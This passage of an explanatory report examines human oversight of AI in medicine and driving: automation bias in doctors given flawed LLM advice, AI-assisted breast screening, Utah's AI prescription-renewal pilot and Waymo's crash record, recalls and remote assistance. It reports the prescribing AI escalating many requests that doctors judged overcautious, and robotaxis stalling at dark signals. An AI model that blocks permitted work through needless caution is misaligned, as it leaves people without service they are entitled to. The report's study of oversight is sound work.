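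The recall data provide little evidence about specialised chatbots, because none of the 1,016 authorised devices in an analysis that *Knowledge-Practice Performance Gap in Clinical Large Language Models* cites used a large language model as of 2024. But the problem of intended use applies to chatbots too. When a tool has a fixed purpose, a deployer can measure a definite error rate and check it against its own patients, but that rate holds only for the people and conditions in the test. AI Consult was tested with trained clinicians who had examined the patient and could reject its advice. If Penda offered the same tool to patients at home, the model and the guidelines would be unchanged, but the Oxford trial suggests that its advice could become much less reliable.

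## Does a professional's sign-off catch the machine's errors?

A professional's sign-off catches some of a machine's errors, but doctors in experiments often accepted wrong advice, even when they had long experience or training in AI. The strongest results in AI's favour come from breast screening, where a large Swedish trial used AI to decide how many radiologists should read each scan and found more cancers with less work.

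Most specialised AI depends on a sign-off. The tool marks a scan or proposes a diagnosis, and a licensed professional accepts or rejects it. Suppose that a tool is wrong in 10% of cases and that a doctor working alone would be wrong in 20%. If the doctor judges every case independently, and the two find different cases hard, a wrong answer gets past both only 2% of the time. If the doctor accepts half of the tool's answers without checking them, the figure triples:

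wrong answers accepted = tool's error rate × (share unchecked + share checked × doctor's error rate) = 0.10 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 6%

Even the 2% is optimistic, because a blurred scan is hard for both of them. For a sign-off to work, four conditions have to hold:

- The professional knows enough to reach a judgement without the tool.
- The professional has time to do so.
- The grounds for the output are visible, such as a marked region on a scan or a cited guideline.
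- The professional is free to disagree with the tool.

Even when these conditions seem to hold, a professional can miss a machine's errors because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite available evidence that it is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning, reports that researchers first described this bias in aviation.

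### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran in 2025 with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All the doctors had completed a 20-hour AI course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as conventional sources. Half of the doctors received the model's recommendations unaltered, while the other half received a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

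Reviewers who didn't know which group each doctor was in scored the doctors' reasoning. Doctors given sound advice averaged 84.9%, and those given the flawed set of advice averaged 73.3%, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. Their leading diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in each group used the model, although they didn't have to.

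Only half of the cases contained errors, so if those cases account for the whole gap, the flawed advice lowered scores by about 28 points on each of them. But the comparison group had correct advice, which may have raised its scores, so part of the gap may reflect that help rather than harm from the errors. Separating the two effects would have required a third group working without AI. Lack of time is not an obvious explanation, since the doctors had more than 12 minutes per case.

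Experience offers some protection. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
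|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures can't predict what happens in a hospital. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves and made far more of them wrong than a real product would, and no patient depended on the answer.

A smaller study did compare readers with and without AI. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases both ways. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. When the AI misses a tumour, it shows the reader no finding to question. The test set contained unusually many AI errors, but the result still casts doubt on relying on a sign-off.

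Showing the tool's reasoning doesn't necessarily help. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which people deferred more to an AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. Among doctors, the effect was particularly strong when a language model's explanation came first. Sánchez adds that many explanations are approximations computed after the prediction, so they may not reflect how the model reached it. Doctors can inspect a region the tool has marked, but a fluent paragraph may persuade them without giving them anything to inspect.

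Doctors don't always defer to AI, though. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot experiment mostly with nurses, participants accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study of 223 dermatologists, who relied little on AI overall. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial in real consultations, found no sign in doctors' notes that they had adopted the chatbot's assessments wholesale, but this doesn't show whether they would have caught a mistake.

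Doctors can also reject correct advice. Sánchez cites a trial in which 50 doctors worked through complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those without it, while the model alone scored 92%. The trial didn't establish why the doctors gained so little, but it suggests that simply telling doctors to be more sceptical could do harm, because they would also reject more good advice.

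They need a way to tell the two apart. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested one with 72 doctors with AI training. They again used six cases, three with planted errors, this time with ChatGPT-5.1. One group saw only the recommendations. The other also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. The researchers derived these ratings from the average of three other language models. The second group scored 7.6 points higher, with a margin of error from 1.4 to 13.9, according to the trial's abstract.

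The result is promising, but it changes the sign-off, because the doctor now reads the verdict of three more models that check the first one. If all four miss the same error, the doctor will see a green light and have even more reason to agree.

No participant in these experiments had to defend overruling the tool, so the experiments can't test how free professionals are to disagree with it. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Allan Tucker, a professor of AI at Brunel University of London, raises the problem that an expert who overrules an AI and turns out to be wrong has to justify the decision. Agreeing may therefore look like the safer choice.

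### Does using AI erode the skill that oversight needs?

Doctors who rely on a tool to spot abnormalities may get worse at spotting them on their own. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, and doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers.

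*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) covers four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps in late 2021. The centres then switched the AI on or off according to the date, so the same doctors still did some examinations without it. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

| Period | Examinations | Adenoma detection rate |
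|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI, unaided | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI switched on | 734 | 25.3% |

The unaided rate fell by 6 percentage points, with a margin of error from 1.6 to 10.5. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to the prompts become less motivated and less focused without them.

However, the study compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could be responsible. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London told the Science Media Centre that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that busier doctors may find less. Most of the increase came after Poland suspended its screening programme, which let the centres take more people from their waiting lists. The patients may therefore have differed too, although the fall in detection remained after the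 researchers adjusted for age and sex. Osmani also doubted that doctors with an average of over 27 years' experience could lose a skill in three months, and they may only have changed their habits.

The examinations with AI give his objection some support. Their detection rate was also below the original unaided rate, though that difference could be due to chance. A heavier workload would lower detection with or without the AI, but a loss of unaided skill doesn't easily explain why doctors using the AI did no better than they had before it arrived. The number of advanced adenomas (the more dangerous kind) found per examination also stayed about the same.

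In a published letter, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accept the study's result but interpret it differently. They call it "skill reallocation", because a doctor who can count on prompts may spend less effort on scanning each frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel. They think this becomes unsafe only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend practising regularly with the AI off and measuring performance separately with and without it. In their reply, Budzyń and colleagues describe their study as a source of hypotheses rather than firm conclusions, and call for randomised trials.

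If the effect is real, it also casts doubt on the size of the benefit found in earlier trials of AI. Sánchez cites a randomised trial of 685 patients in which AI raised the detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8%. Budzyń and colleagues point out that doctors in such trials may already have grown used to AI, which would lower their unaided detection rate and exaggerate the benefit. A hospital can check whether its own staff are affected by measuring their unaided performance before it installs the tool and at intervals afterwards.

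### Dividing the work in breast screening

The strongest evidence that radiologists and AI can work well together comes from the MASAI trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either this procedure or AI-supported reading. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9 and two read those that scored 10, as *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* explains. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

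*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the trial's final results on missed cancers. The table combines them with the earlier results on detection and workload.

| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
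| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Reading workload | 44% lower | – |

Cancers diagnosed between screenings, called interval cancers, are the best test of whether the radiologists relaxed too much. If they had passed mammograms with low scores too readily, more tumours should have been diagnosed in the following two years. Instead there were 82 in the AI group and 93 in the group without AI. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer, but the difference could be due to chance. The researchers set out to show that the rate was no more than 20% higher with AI. They narrowly succeeded, as the margin of error ran from 35% lower to 18% higher.

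The extra detections are harder to interpret. AI-supported reading found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, but only about 0.2 fewer appeared between screenings. Some of the other extra cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, and some might never have caused harm. Sánchez notes that the trial didn't measure overdiagnosis (finding cancers that would never have affected the patient) or deaths from breast cancer.

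MASAI had radiologists read every mammogram at least once, rather than approve a verdict on every woman. Reading 1,000 mammograms twice takes 2,000 readings, so a 44% cut leaves about 1,120, enough for one reading per woman and a second for roughly 120 of them. In Norwegian data, the software version MASAI used gave its top score to 87% of the cancers found by screening. If the same held in Sweden, a second reader would see a cancer about once in 20 mammograms instead of once in 150, which should make it easier to stay alert.

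Dividing the work can also keep the two judgements independent. In ScreenTrustCAD, a Swedish study, one radiologist with AI in place of the second found at least as many cancers as two radiologists did, according to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*. The study also tried AI as a third reader, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes. The radiologists didn't see the AI's results, so automation bias couldn't affect their first judgements. Any mammogram above a set risk score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out.

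Sánchez offers another reason why mammography differs from the diagnostic experiments. A radiologist can inspect a marked area quickly, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as reaching one. This is a hypothesis, though it fits both sets of results. If it is right, MASAI's success is weak evidence of how well a doctor would check a chatbot's diagnosis before approving it.

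Dividing the work also creates a risk for the group that gets less attention. In the Norwegian data, the AI version used in MASAI scored 55% of interval cancers below 10. Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist would have looked at those mammograms. If a clinic let the AI clear low-scoring mammograms by itself, no radiologist would look at them, and MASAI provides no evidence about the consequences.

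### Systems that act without a clinician

Some medical AI already works without a sign-off. Sánchez describes a trial of a system that checks eye images for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. No specialist reviewed its results at the point of care. Among 900 people with diabetes, it had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, which met the targets agreed in advance with the US Food and Drug Administration.

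Here, the narrow task and advance testing replace the sign-off. The system answers one question about one disease, and a positive result sends the patient to a specialist, who can correct a false alarm. Nobody checks the negative results. The system would miss about 13 of every 100 people with the disease, and those errors might go unnoticed until the patients' next eye test. A clinic could reduce this risk by having specialists reread a sample of the negative results.

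Utah's pilot with Doctronic is riskier because an approved request gives someone a drug, so its limits are detailed. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* allows the AI to renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. The AI can't start a new prescription, change a treatment or handle controlled substances. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company also restricted the AI to 191 common drugs, including psychiatric medicines and birth control.

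Limiting the AI to a narrow list of drugs doesn't ensure that it has enough information about the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (May 2026) considered whether the pilot should require access to the patient's health record. Without the record, the system may depend on patients to mention a new diagnosis or a drug another doctor prescribed.

When the AI finds a reason for doubt, it escalates the request to a doctor. ACDIS's *Clinicians mostly agreed with AI prescribing pilot’s renewal recommendations*, from an association of clinical documentation specialists, gives figures for the first five months:

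| AI's decision | Share of requests | Doctors' verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Recommend renewal | 72% | Agreed with 91% |
| Escalate to a doctor | 28% | Judged 31% overcautious |

In about six or seven of every 100 requests, then, the AI recommended a renewal that the reviewing doctor didn't agree with. Before the launch, Doctronic said its system matched doctors' treatment plans 99% of the time (Deseret News, 2026), though that is a different measure.

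A disagreement between the AI and a doctor doesn't mean that a patient would have come to harm. After about three months, with doctors still reviewing every order, the state office had received no reports of serious safety incidents. Doctronic had rated the disagreements from "no risk" to "minor-to-moderate risk". Outside testers found weaknesses that someone might exploit on purpose, but the office judged that the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely. The office had no robust evidence of benefits yet.

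The 91% may also overstate how well the system performs. The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors, and the experiments on automation bias suggest that people who see a recommendation first are more likely to agree with it. A better test would give the same requests to outside doctors who can't see the AI's answer. Fierce Healthcare reported that an independent review had begun by the pilot's seventh month.

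When the medical licensing board asked for a halt to the pilot, the Utah Department of Commerce (2026) defended it by citing the doctors' review. But that review covers only the first phase, and the pilot is meant to remove it. The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents specialists in internal medicine, wrote to the board in June urging it to press for continued physician oversight.

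If doctors stop approving each order, they can review a sample instead, but a small sample can miss rare, serious errors, just as tests of agents can. If reviewers find no serious errors in n randomly chosen prescription renewals, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3 ÷ n. That limit is 1% for a sample of 300, and lowering it to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 renewals with no serious errors. Reports from patients can also reveal errors, but only if a patient connects an illness with the renewed drug.

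Insurance can compensate an injured patient, and an insurer that expects to pay may insist on a shorter drug list or more sampling. But insurance can't stop a wrong renewal from reaching the pharmacy. To prevent or catch such errors, an automated system depends on its drug list, its escalation rules and whatever the pharmacist notices.

By October 2026, Utah had expanded the experiment to include pilots with the companies Legion, Nolla and August AI, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on, according to *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026).

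## How safe are driverless vehicles, and who watches them?

On city streets, Waymo's driverless cars have far fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but they haven't driven far enough to show whether they also reduce deaths. Nobody watches each car continuously. Remote staff respond when a car's software requests help, and the company and regulators study incidents afterwards. This oversight has failed to fix some faults that a whole fleet can share, such as driving past stopped school buses.

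### Where the driver's job ends

SAE International, a body that sets engineering standards, grades driving automation from 0 to 5.

| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Warns, or intervenes briefly | Drives |
| 1 | Steers or controls speed | Drives, with help |
| 2 | Steers and controls speed | Watches the road and steps in when needed |
| 3 | Drives in certain conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
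| 4 | Drives in certain conditions and can stop safely without help | Nothing |
| 5 | Drives anywhere a person could | Nothing |

For oversight, the important distinction is between systems that need an attentive driver and systems that need no driver. At Level 2, the driver monitors the system and can interrupt it. At Level 4, which includes Waymo's robotaxis, nobody in the car has to do this. Level 3 is an awkward compromise because the driver may stop watching but must be ready to resume watching.

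The developer sets the limits of the "certain conditions", such as roads, weather and speeds, which together are called the operational design domain. A Level 4 car should stay inside its domain and, if it can't continue, bring itself to a safe state, such as parked at the kerb. Software can enforce part of this by refusing any route that leaves the mapped area. The rest is harder to enforce because the car has to recognise changes that aren't on its map, such as a lane that a road crew closed overnight.

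Level 2 systems rely on a person to back up the machine, but people are bad at watching a system that almost never needs them. In a test-track experiment published in 2018, Trent Victor, then at Volvo, and his colleagues had people supervise a very reliable driving system for about half an hour. The system then failed to react to an obstacle in the lane, and 21 of 76 drivers hit it while looking straight at it. These drivers knew the system had limits, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but they apparently expected the car to deal with the obstacle.

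Attention also declines with use. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed a small group of drivers. Those with a Level 2 system were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month as at the start. Similarly, the Claude Code testers approved more dangerous commands later in a session.

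A driver who notices a request to take over still needs time to do so. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies and found an average takeover time of about 2.7 seconds, though in some conditions the average was almost 20 seconds. At 70 miles an hour, a car covers about 85 metres in 2.7 seconds and more than 600 in 20. Many of these experiments used simulators, so the times on real roads could differ.

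Removing the driver avoids these problems, but it also removes the one person who could catch an error within a second or two. Safety then depends much more on how well the system drives.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, has published the largest set of results. It reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The table compares its crashes with the number expected for human drivers over the same distance. The counts in the first three rows are calculated from the percentages and differences that Waymo publishes.

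| Type of crash | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |
| Injury crash with a pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% |
| Injury crash with a cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% |
| Injury crash with a motorcyclist | 8 | 43 | 82% |

The expected number of crashes is a benchmark rate multiplied by Waymo's mileage. To calculate that rate, Waymo's researchers start with police crash records and official estimates of the miles people drive in the counties where the company operates. They include only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways. They give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most, because dense districts have more crashes per mile.

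They also count vehicles in crashes rather than crashes, because Waymo's rate counts each of its own cars that crashes. If two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, there is one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed after 100. US crashes reported to the police involve about 1.8 vehicles on average, so comparing Waymo's rate with the number of human crashes per mile would make Waymo look much worse than it is.

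Waymo also raises the human benchmark for crashes with any injury, but not the one for serious injuries, to account for unreported crashes. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to police, whereas Waymo must report all of its own. Without this adjustment, Waymo's reduction in injury crashes compared with human drivers would be about 74% instead of 82%.

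The serious-injury figure is based on about three crashes, two in San Francisco and one in Phoenix. With so few crashes, the 95% confidence interval for the expected number is wide, from 0.6 to 8.8. If the benchmark of 58 is right, that corresponds to a reduction of between about 85% and 99%. The count could also still rise, because Waymo has to request police reports and leaves a crash out of this category until its report arrives. A fourth crash would lower the reduction to 93%.

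The estimate has been stable, at 92% over 170 million miles in Waymo's March 2026 update and 94% over 220 million miles in its June 2026 update.

### Objections to the comparison

Waymo did this analysis itself. Quartz, citing the Los Angeles Times, reports that critics want more independent evaluations because much of the evidence comes from the company or its partners. Waymo replies that its crash counts come from reports it must file with NHTSA, that anyone can download the data, and that peer-reviewed journals have published its methods, most recently with results for 56.7 million miles. Waymo employees wrote those papers, including Victor, who joined after his work at Volvo. In a comment published by Waymo, Carol Flannagan, a road-safety researcher at the University of Michigan, said that the company now drives enough miles for direct comparisons and that it pays serious attention to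 differences between the data sources in its methods.

Public data make it hard to hide a crash, but Waymo still chooses the benchmark. That benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, as well as old cars without modern safety features. A careful, sober driver in a new car would have fewer crashes. Waymo argues that the average driver is the right standard for judging how its cars affect road safety, and that nobody knows how many miles people drive sober. Even if a fairer benchmark were half as high, at 29 serious crashes instead of 58, Waymo's three would still be 90% fewer.

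Insurance claims provide a check that doesn't rely on police records. The reinsurer Swiss Re studied 3.8 million Waymo miles and found 76% fewer property damage claims than for human drivers, and no bodily injury claims. A later study of 25 million miles, which Waymo says is still under peer review, compared Waymo's cars with two groups of human-driven vehicles.

| Comparison group | Fewer property damage claims | Fewer bodily injury claims |
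|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% | 92% |
| Vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% | 90% |

So newer cars account for little of the gap. This research isn't fully independent either, because Swiss Re worked with Waymo on it, but an insurer has its own reasons to want accurate numbers.

Waymo's cars sometimes drive empty, for example to a charging depot, which could lower their injury rate because nobody is inside to be hurt. Waymo responds that it counts injuries to everyone in a crash, including people outside its car, and that airbags open whether or not anyone is aboard. The reductions in airbag deployments and injuries are similar, which supports Waymo's response.

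Another objection is that a cautious driverless car might cause crashes by braking when other drivers don't expect it. Waymo counts such crashes regardless of fault if its own car was hit, but it wouldn't count a crash between two other cars swerving around a stopped Waymo. Of its 183 injury crashes, 88 were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles. That is 48% fewer than the benchmark, a much smaller improvement than the 96% reduction at intersections.

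A harder objection to answer, which Quartz attributes to analysts, is that Waymo's cars are restricted to mapped urban roads. Comparing the same areas makes the result fair for those areas, but it provides no evidence about country roads or snow. Waymo also leaves freeways out of the comparison because it has driven too few miles on them.

### What the mileage shows about deaths

Deaths are so rare that even hundreds of millions of miles give little information about them. Suppose that fatal crashes occur at random at a constant rate *r* per mile. The chance of none in *n* miles is:

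P(no fatal crashes) = e^(−rn)

This falls to 5% when *rn* is about 3, which gives the same 3/*n* limit (the "rule of three") as for Utah's prescription renewals.

For 271.3 million miles, the bound is 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles. NHTSA estimates that the US death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024, so even no deaths over that distance would only just show that Waymo was doing better than the national average.

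Waymo's record includes a fatal crash in San Francisco in January 2025, when a speeding car hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and a person in another car died. Waymo counts about three serious crashes, including any fatal ones, so there can't have been more than about three fatal crashes unless late police reports add to the count.

| Fatal crashes in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Chance of this few if the true rate were 1.2 |
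|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1 | 4% |
| 1 | 1.7 | 16% |
| 2 | 2.3 | 37% |
| 3 | 2.9 | 59% |

With even one fatal crash, the data can't rule out that Waymo is as deadly as the average driver. The comparison between crashes involving a Waymo and national deaths per mile is also rough. It is a little unfair to Waymo because most crashes involve more than one vehicle. On the other hand, the national rate includes fast rural roads, where crashes are more often fatal. Waymo accepts that it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths.

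There is some indirect evidence that Waymo's cars reduce deaths. They obey speed limits and eliminate drink-driving, and both speeding and drink-driving contribute to many deaths. Waymo's researchers also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation and replaced one of the drivers with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced a driver who had to respond to someone else's mistake. A large fall in serious injuries makes a fall in deaths likely too, though this hasn't been measured directly.

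### Faults that a whole fleet can share

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains why its cars passed stopped school buses, which is dangerous because children may be crossing the road. The software had long included a feature to keep cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. As a result, a car that had correctly stopped for a school bus might calculate that it was in the way and drive on while the bus's red lights were still flashing.

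Waymo recorded the first case of the fault on 22 September and found the cause in October. It installed a fix on every car between 5 and 17 November and declared a recall in December. A software recall need not involve returning vehicles to a garage. The company knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

The fix may not have worked. NHTSA opened a query into the recall on 6 November 2026, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents under review happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing. NHTSA wants to find out, among other things, whether these later incidents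 have a different cause from the first ones.

Freeway construction zones have caused similar trouble. In April 2026, Waymo cars drove past ramp closure signs into work zones in Phoenix six times, five of them on one day. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo stopped freeway driving, updated its software and began returning to freeways on 25 June.

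Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and another three on 9 November. Three cars entered a construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). A day later, another car tried to pass police officers who were running a traffic break. Hogan explains in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis* that during a traffic break, a patrol car weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Drivers who have never seen a traffic break usually work out that they should stay behind the patrol car. Hogan argues that driverless cars handle improvised social situations like this worst, because no rule of the road covers them.

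California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo then suspended freeway trips everywhere else. It had offered them in five areas (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*).

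On 19 November, Waymo filed two more recalls. One covers closed freeway lanes, and Waymo had no software fix for it when Claims Journal published *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The other covers junctions where a police officer directs traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer who was then briefly hidden from view. Waymo had finished installing a fix for this problem on 6 November.

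None of the 11 closed-lane incidents caused a collision or injury, as Waymo stresses, but 11 are too few to show that the risk was low. Even if each had a 20% chance of ending in a collision, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none. The regulator had good reason not to wait for a crash, because road workers were in some of those lanes.

#### How many cars are affected?

News reports give different numbers for these recalls, mostly because Waymo's fleet kept growing and each filing gives the number of cars affected at the time.

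| Recall | Fault | Vehicles |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hitting roadway barriers | 1,212 |
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 |
| May 2026 | Not stopping for flooded lanes | 3,791 |
| June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 |
| November 2026 (two recalls) | Entering closed freeway lanes; not staying stopped for hand signals | 4,488 |

The May figures come from NHTSA's *Software May Cause Vehicle to Hit Roadway Barrier* (2025) and *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Rivers gives the November figure from the recall documents. The two November recalls appear to cover the same 4,488 cars, so adding them would count each car twice. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that put the November recalls at 3,871 vehicles. This matches the June figure, so someone probably copied it from the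 earlier filing.

NHTSA's school-bus query covers 2,895 vehicles, 172 fewer than the recall it examines. That may be because some of the recalled cars have since left the fleet, but this is a guess.

#### Why a good average doesn't rule out a shared fault

Human drivers mostly make their mistakes independently, so if one misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly. Waymo's cars run the same software, so if one car mishandles a situation, the next is likely to mishandle it too. This is how seven cars could enter closed lanes on a single day.

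The citations for passing school buses involved no collision, so they don't appear in the crash average over 271 million miles. Even a fault that did serious harm might change that average little. If one had caused ten more crashes with serious injuries, Waymo would have had 13 against a human benchmark of 58, still 78% fewer. That would not reassure the parents of children hit beside a school bus, and a regulator would be right to treat the fault as a defect.

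The average also combines many versions of the software. Waymo drives more than 4 million miles a week, so a release that runs for four weeks covers about 16 million miles, over which human drivers would have about 3.4 serious-injury crashes. A month with no such crash would be only modest evidence that the new release was safer than human drivers, and much too little to show that it had introduced no rare fault.

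Shared software also lets a company fix its whole fleet quickly. In November 2025, Waymo updated more than 3,000 cars in 12 days, faster than anyone could retrain 3,000 human drivers. But the speed helps only if the fix works, and the school-bus and freeway cases suggest that Waymo's tests before release did not cover enough variations of the same situation. Regulators can respond, as California did, by shrinking the operational design domain until the company has better evidence. That seems proportionate, since it stops the dangerous behaviour while keeping the cars on the streets where their record is strong.

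### What remote staff can and can't do

When the software cannot clearly interpret a scene, the car can send a request to a remote assistant. The assistant sees the car's camera images and answers a question, such as whether a road is closed, or suggests a path around an obstacle. The car's software still does the driving and can reject the suggestion. Waymo describes this help as information about the car's surroundings, and says an outside audit found its programme in line with industry best practice.

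Remote assistants therefore don't supervise in the way a Level 2 driver does. They generally see a problem only after the software has recognised it. A car that wrongly computes that it should pull away from a school bus may never request help. Assistants also can't prevent a crash that develops in seconds. At 65 miles an hour, a car travels about 290 metres in the ten seconds an assistant might take to look at the images and reply. Assistants are most useful once a car has stopped or slowed down and needs help to get going again. After the spring incidents, Waymo also gave them more ability to help a car that had entered a freeway construction zone.

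A small staff can serve a large fleet because most cars need no help at any given moment. Waymo told a US senator in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistants on duty at any time for roughly 3,000 cars, or one person for about 43 cars.

Whether that is enough depends on how often cars ask for help and on whether they ask at the same time:

staff needed = number of cars × requests per car per hour × hours per request

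Suppose each car sends one request an hour and each request takes 30 seconds. Then 3,000 cars keep 25 people busy, and 70 people are more than enough. Now suppose something goes wrong in one city and 800 cars there each send a request every five minutes. Those cars alone need 80 people, more than the 70 available, so the queue grows for as long as the problem lasts and the cars wait in the road.

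Something like this happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 130,000 customers and traffic lights went dark across much of the city. Waymo's software correctly treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, but it sometimes requested confirmation from a remote assistant first. This precaution had caused no trouble in small outages. Waymo said afterwards that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in requests led to delays. Cars stood still at junctions and added to the congestion, and the company suspended its service.

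Each car behaved cautiously, and a stationary car is usually safe, but hundreds of them stopped at busy junctions during an emergency can block fire engines and ambulances. Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional outages so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. This reduces the load on remote staff but removes a human check when the streets are least predictable. A regulator who wants to know whether a fleet has enough remote staff would learn more from a simulated citywide power cut than from the ratio of staff to cars on an ordinary day.

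## What makes robots harder to stop safely?

Robots are harder to stop safely than software because cutting the power does not always make them harmless. An arm bolted to a factory floor can lock its joints when the power goes off. A two-legged robot needs power to stay upright, so an emergency stop can make it fall on someone nearby. The usual safeguard is a simple protective layer that works separately from the AI models. Standards for these layers are mature for factory arms but unfinished for robots that balance, and homes are the hardest place to apply them.

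### How a robot turns a request into movement

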